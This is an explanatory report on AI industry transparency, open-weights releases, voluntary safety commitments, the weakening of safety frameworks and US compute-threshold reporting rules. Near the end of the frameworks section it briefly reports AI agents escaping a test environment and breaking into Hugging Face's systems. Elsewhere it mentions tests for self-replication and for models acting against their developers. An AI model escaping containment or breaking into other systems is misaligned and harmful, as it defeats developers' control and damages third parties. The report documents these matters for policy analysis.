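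Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure this secrecy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. A company earns one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100. The list covers what went into a model (such as data, labour and computation), the model itself and its risks, and how people use it.

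| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports, researchers searched for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

Average transparency scores rose and then fell sharply, partly because the researchers changed their methods. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones, some of them deliberately stricter. It also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI, which scored 14.

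Other evidence from the same project supports a real decline. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025 they contacted 23 and seven sent reports. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral reported in 2024 but not in 2025. A few companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. For example, AI21 revealed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its leading model, but gave no such figure for its 2025 model.

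Meta came first in the 2023 transparency rankings, when it was scored on Llama 2, and OpenAI came second among the six companies that appear in every edition. By 2025, Meta was last of those six and OpenAI second-to-last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a single year, while IBM's reached 95, the highest any company has achieved.

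Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain nothing from a high one. If so, these companies still have a norm of disclosure, but a weak one, under which a company need only avoid being much less open than its peers.

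### The swings over open weights

While companies were publishing less about how they trained their models, some began giving away the models themselves. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them, open to anyone, on the anonymous forum 4chan.

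Restricted access of this kind, unlike an API, depends on every recipient keeping the file private. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. Six weeks later, within five months of announcing restricted access, Meta abandoned it and released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which affected only its largest rivals.

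Zuckerberg defended open weights at length in July 2024, noting that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, when Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory to build "superintelligence", he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

By then Chinese companies had taken the lead in open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

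OpenAI had postponed the release that July to run more safety tests. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. This fits the reasoning behind staged release, but OpenAI tested in private and did not release weaker versions first.

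By September 2026 closed models still led, though not by much. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox's maker Mozilla, cites a ranking in which the four best models were closed and the next four open. The report estimates that open models take about four months to catch up. Eight of the ten models that developers used most through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so these figures overstate open models' share of all use.

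In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the weights of their leading models. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of weaker models, and Anthropic has never published any. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download many of their best models. American policy on open weights is also unsettled. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September that in the previous six weeks a major US laboratory had returned to open weights, and Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

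Secrecy about training has remained the norm even among companies that release their models' weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the 2025 index, below the overall average. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for.

### October 2026: the proofs without the model

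OpenAI has recently published a lot of mathematics while withholding the models that produced it. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its researchers did not share the technical details and did not plan to release the model for months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

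On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten research results from an internal version of its next major model (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks later (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's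 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Mathematicians had tried to set a norm a week earlier. On 29 September an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group feared "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of their research.

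OpenAI had helped to assemble the advisory group and said it followed the group's advice on publication. But TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company refused to stop using private models. OpenAI argued that testing its internal models on mathematics would help it develop better tools for science. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

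Withholding a model hinders verification less in mathematics than in machine learning. A reader can check a proof without knowing what wrote it, and Lean makes this easier, but checking a claim about training requires the data or the code. Without the model, however, outside mathematicians cannot produce such results themselves.

### Safety and competition as motives

Both of the reasons OpenAI gave in 2023, competition and safety, could apply to most of what companies withhold. A better training method would help a rival, and it might also help a reckless or malicious developer. A company that fears a race to build dangerous AI also has a safety reason to keep its methods from rivals. Companies may also keep their training data secret because authors and publishers sue over it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case in 2025.

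The evidence for commercial motives is stronger. Sutskever ranked competition first when he explained the GPT-4 report. According to its researchers, DeepMind held back results that made Google's own models look weak, and it is hard to see how a criminal could have used those. Companies have also been slow to publish safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It still had not published one by 9 April, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published the equivalent for its Deep Research model weeks late. California has since made some safety disclosure compulsory.

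Competition also explains the changes in policy on open weights quite well. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away Llama 2 cost it little, and the release hurt companies that sold access to models. Chinese developers, mostly somewhat behind the frontier, gained users by publishing their weights. OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek had shown how popular they could be. If misuse were their main concern, companies that publish weights but withhold their data would do the opposite, because an attacker gets far more from the weights than from a list of training sources, which would mostly interest rivals and copyright lawyers.

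Some evidence points to safety motives too. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell when it predicted in its charter that it would publish less. It also delayed gpt-oss, somewhat to its own disadvantage, to run tests that could have stopped the release. IBM's score of 95 shows that competition doesn't push every company towards secrecy. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies tend to score higher on the index. But IBM doesn't build frontier models, so it probably has fewer secrets worth keeping.

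A company's reasons for withholding information are easiest to infer when the information would help only rivals or only attackers. A company worried about misuse would likely withhold ways of defeating a model's safeguards but publish unflattering test scores. A company worried about competitors has more reason to hide the scores.

Another way to test a reason for secrecy is to see whether the secrecy continues after the reason expires. OpenAI still hasn't published the size of GPT-4. Anyone can now download better models, so disclosing it would hardly be dangerous, and rivals would learn little from it. The remaining possible reasons are fear of lawsuits, at least over the data, and habit. If the reason is habit, secrecy about training has reached the stage that Finnemore and Sikkink call internalisation, and it could persist even where it no longer benefits anyone.

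OpenAI gives up revenue for as long as it doesn't sell access to the model behind the October manuscripts, which makes a safety motive for withholding it more believable than for withholding a parameter count. But the model may also be too expensive to offer widely, or worth more to OpenAI as a private research tool. The company has said only that it is working to release the model responsibly. It could make the safety explanation testable by naming in advance the tests the model must pass and then publishing the results. If it instead released the model just after a rival launched something equally capable, that would suggest competition prompted the release.

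## 2023 to 2026: Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, seven AI companies promised the US government that they would test powerful new models before releasing them. By early 2025 most leading laboratories had also published a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. They have since loosened several of these frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, regardless of what its rivals were doing, whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

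### From ChatGPT to the White House commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored in around the bottom 10%.

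The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

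In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and this time so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

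The executives could readily sign the statement because it didn't require them to do anything in particular. The March letter specified an actor, an action and a length of time, which makes it a proposal for a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense. A laboratory that followed it would have had to stop work, perhaps while its rivals continued.

On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe them in detail. The companies agreed to:

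- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated images and sound
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so GPT-4 was exempt. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September. The White House changed the scope for these eight to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Apple signed in July 2024.

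### Why companies agreed so quickly

The jump in capability mattered mainly because people could see it. Few politicians tried GPT-3, whose users had to apply for access, but ChatGPT was free and required no technical skill. Hinton and Bengio then made the warnings harder to dismiss, because they had helped invent the technology.

By the end of March 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and Yoshua Bengio had signed the open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful models, but neither was enough to produce a pause. In July, the US government asked AI companies for voluntary commitments that required much less of them.

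Political pressure had grown quickly in between. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twelve days later Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The White House announced the commitments in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* and said that an executive order and legislation would follow. The companies therefore had good reason to expect binding rules, and they agreed to keep their promises only until those rules took effect.

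By signing, a company could help shape future rules, preferably around what it already did. Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its existing safety measures overlapped significantly with the commitments. Companies were also lobbying in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to soften its AI Act while its CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

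Political demand best explains the timing, since seven competitors rarely agree on one text on the same day unless somebody organises it. The commitments required little of the companies, which probably explains why so many agreed. The July signing was therefore not a cascade, but the spread of safety frameworks over the next 18 months looks more like one.

### How a safety framework works

In the White House commitments, companies promised to test their models, but not to do anything specific if a test found danger. Anthropic (2023) tried to fill this gap with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

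Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copying the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it had four parts:

- The *capability threshold* defined when a model became dangerous. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It also reached level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.
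- The *evaluation* checked whether a model was near the threshold. Anthropic promised to test every three months, and to leave a margin so that the tests would give warning before a model became dangerous.
- The *required safeguards* came in two kinds. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and other non-state attackers probably couldn't beat. Before releasing one, it had to let expert testers, called red-teamers, try to misuse the model, and they had to find no risk of catastrophe.
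- The *promise to pause* applied if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic would then stop training more capable models, delay their release, or both.

Without a promise to pause, a company could cross a threshold, fail to build the safeguard and keep developing its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written at the British government's request, described this promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. Anthropic expected the promise to motivate its staff, who would have to solve the safety problem before they could build the next model.

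In a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were already dangerous, because accepting it could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, which Williams and Freund give in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

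Anthropic has applied most of its safety policy once, in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its newest model had crossed the level 3 threshold for biological and chemical weapons. As a precaution, it turned on the level 3 safeguards, including programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to pause.

### The spread of frameworks and the Seoul commitments

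OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) credits its own example for both. That is plausible, but the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading American AI companies, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company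 also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

If signing at Seoul counts as adoption, companies adopted the norm eight months after Anthropic's first policy. They took longer to act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of which were among the original 16 signatories at Seoul. The other six signatories were not on the list, well after the deadline for publishing a framework.

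The duty to publish a framework has since become law in some places. California requires one from large developers, and the European Union accepts one as part of the evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. These laws made frameworks less likely to disappear but left companies a lot of freedom over what to put in them.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores,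 all at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weak protection is worrying because a thief who copies the weights can remove most other safeguards. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have a reasonable motive for keeping their defences private. Some of the 11 also mostly use other firms' models, so they have few weights to protect.

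The 53% score therefore reflects only what public documents show, and some companies probably do more. It may also overstate the commitments' effect, because companies earned points for things they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report after six months on what they changed, which would have helped to show which actions resulted from the commitments.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the standard is high, since airlines and reactor operators have had decades to develop their methods. However, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores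 were already possible.

Most of the frameworks had fairly clear procedures for deciding whether to release a model. They were much weaker on risks that nobody has listed yet, where nine of the twelve companies scored zero, and on keeping control of a model that acts against its developer, where the median score was 6%. Most companies also described pausing with phrases such as "may consider", so an outsider could hardly tell whether they had broken the commitment.

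Anthropic has admitted some breaches of its own policy, all of them small. In an October 2024 entry on its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. The company judged the risk minimal.

No outside body could have punished these lapses. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability and on resilience, or ability to survive stress. He found no forum where a company has to justify a change to its commitments and nobody who can penalize it for one. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings. California's law now provides a penalty, a fine of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own framework.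 This may also lead companies to write less into their frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to violate.

### How companies revised their frameworks

| Date | Company | Main change | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months instead of three, and a broader exception for reckless rivals | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Shifts among frontier developers |
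| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| August 2025 | xAI | Drops a promise of outside tests of its safeguards | No clear reason |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Vaguer thresholds, and may weigh its risks against those of competitors' models | No clear reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause unilaterally | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |

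Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety commitments. In February 2025 xAI said it "would" take various steps, including notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it had changed "would" to "may". Google DeepMind changed one threshold from roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which leaves much more room for argument. Stelling and colleagues note that either company may have kept or even tightened its internal practice. Outsiders can't tell, because neither published a clear justification for the weaker wording.

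OpenAI was more open about its clause on rivals. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the pause letter.

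In Granovetter's terms, OpenAI had published an exit threshold of one, meaning that one other company's exit could prompt its own. The conditions slow the exit down, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic had written a similar exception six months earlier, and Google DeepMind added its own version five months later. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their safeguards against one another, a company that lowers its own also lowers the standard for the rest.

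### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, divided the company's old commitments into things it would do regardless of competitors and recommendations for the whole industry. The stronger measures, such as security against theft by hostile states, became recommendations. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and that if it alone stopped development, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

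Anthropic gave three reasons why the original plan had failed. First, it was unclear whether models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

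An executive told Time magazine, in remarks that Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a list of safety goals against which it would grade itself. It will still delay a very capable model in two cases: when it has a clear lead over everybody else, and when all its serious competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. It no longer promises to stop in a close race against careless rivals, the case that worried people most in 2023.

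Anthropic then made four smaller revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even where it had not committed to do so, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the July version, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such circumstances, but it did not promise to.

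Williams and Freund disliked the third version of Anthropic's policy at first but later came to favor it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break under pressure. They also liked the risk reports, which no other frontier developer produced in the same structured form. But they accept that Anthropic let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports.

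Anthropic's unilateral promise lasted 29 months. The company dropped the promise before any situation required acting on it, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its word. Frameworks in general have weakened, but companies still publish them, test against thresholds and require safeguards.

### Learning or erosion

A company writing rules for AI systems that don't exist yet will get some of them wrong, and it should correct them. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that its policy would need frequent correction, and some later changes look like such corrections. For example, a three-month deadline that leads to rushed tests is a bad rule, and even a company with no competitors might have changed it.

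Others think Anthropic is giving up its promises as they become harder to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

Companies can let their safety commitments erode without acting in bad faith. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that people gradually come to treat breaking a safety rule as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Vaughan developed the idea, which she called the normalization of deviance, by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights, but NASA took each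 safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Managers had previously needed to show that a flight was safe, but by the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues list four conditions that encourage it: pressure to deliver, treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that don't reach the people who decide, and overseers who become too close to those they oversee. They find signs of all four in AI companies, which write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results. But they concede that the revisions so far are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

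One proposed test uses the timing and content of revisions to distinguish learning from eroding standards. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more precise or more demanding. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and exceptions for rivals should become entrenched.

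By this test the record is mixed but leans towards erosion. The evidence of learning comes from Anthropic, which added new thresholds in March 2025 and strengthened outside review in April 2026. Its complaint about ambiguous biology tests also reflects information it didn't have in 2023. But three of the leading companies introduced or broadened exceptions for rivals within a year, and xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their language without explaining why. Anthropic also gave competition as a main reason for its largest change.

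The timing of two changes also looks bad. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model to which it applied that standard. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which covered some of the same ground, so it didn't simply avoid the work. But a company that loosens a requirement just as it would start to apply needs unusually good evidence that the requirement was wrong.

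Version 3 is nevertheless closer to a deliberate retreat under competition than to normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, the people involved don't notice that their standards have slipped, whereas Anthropic announced the change, argued for it at length and described what it was giving up. Normalization of deviance better describes the smaller lapses, such as incomplete tests that the company reviewed afterwards and judged harmless.

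Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as dated records of what managers knew when they proposed each revision. These records could show whether a test result or a rival's launch came first. A serious incident also tests whether companies learn from their mistakes. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that in July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If companies do learn, their next frameworks should include stricter and more specific rules for containing models during testing.

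## 2023 to 2026: Reporting large training runs to the government

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order that the White House had promised alongside the voluntary commitments. Among other things, it required companies to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three states have since passed laws that use the same threshold but impose different duties.

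### Why computation became the trigger

A government that wants early warning of dangerous models needs a test that developers can apply before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use, because they have to reserve the chips and pay for them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training computation a useful proxy for ability, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on standard tests. A high reporting threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large runs.

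*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is more cautious. It says that a model's capabilities are only a rough indicator of its risk, and that training computation is a less direct one. But because computation is relatively easy to measure, the paper still describes it as a useful starting point for regulation.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the total. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. So

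*total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but 38% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. The formula leaves out training after the main run, which adds to the total.

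### The duty in Executive Order 14110

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies had to report:

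- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and what they had done about any problems.

Until Commerce set its own definitions, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power, so the government would learn about the hardware even if a developer did not report the model. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

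The legal basis for the reporting duty was contentious, even though the duty gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release. Congress had passed no law on AI training, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. The Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure.

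The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, replied that this stretched the Act well beyond its purpose, because earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of supply and production. Commerce had a decent case for a survey, since the Act explicitly allows studies of industry. A permanent duty to hand over test results looks more like regulation, and a court might have seen it that way. The order ended before any court settled the question.

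### An unfinished rule and a sudden end

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline for sending it. On 11 September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to disclose every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

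The reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one person's work per company.

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. The rule seems to have remained a proposal, because two months later Trump revoked the order that called for it.

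The revocation was predictable, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump used an order entitled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The order cancelled dozens of Biden's policies on many subjects. Nothing suggests that the reports had proved useless or that companies had refused to file them. The duty ended because the presidency changed hands and the new president needed only a signature to end it. It had lasted just under a year, counted from the survey.

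### Did any model cross the line?

In September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Grok 3 is the first model that Epoch AI estimates passed 10²⁶. Elon Musk's xAI released it in February 2025, about four weeks after the revocation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), also dated February, reported no known model above the threshold.

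But the duty applied to training, which happens well before release. In early January 2025, Musk announced that xAI had finished Grok 3's main training run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the run probably crossed the threshold while the order was still in force, and xAI should have reported it to the government. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Commerce treated companies' reports as confidential.

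xAI probably trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, which puts Colossus almost exactly at the order's threshold for clusters of 10²⁰ operations a second.

So for most of the time it was in force, the reporting duty covered plans, hardware and perhaps a few training runs that were not publicly known. It had little chance to prevent publicly visible harm, and few people outside government had a reason to defend it.

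### California vetoes one bill and passes another

While Commerce was drafting its rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. The bill would have required developers to safeguard against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them.

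Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

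Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to counting computation was probably less decisive than his veto message implied. SB 53 does partly address that objection, because a state department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit frontier models. The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have required safeguards, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals had included outside audits and a "kill switch". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported SB 53, two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless it was amended.

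The law requires any company that trains a model above the threshold to publish basic facts about the model at release and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the company must also publish and follow a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

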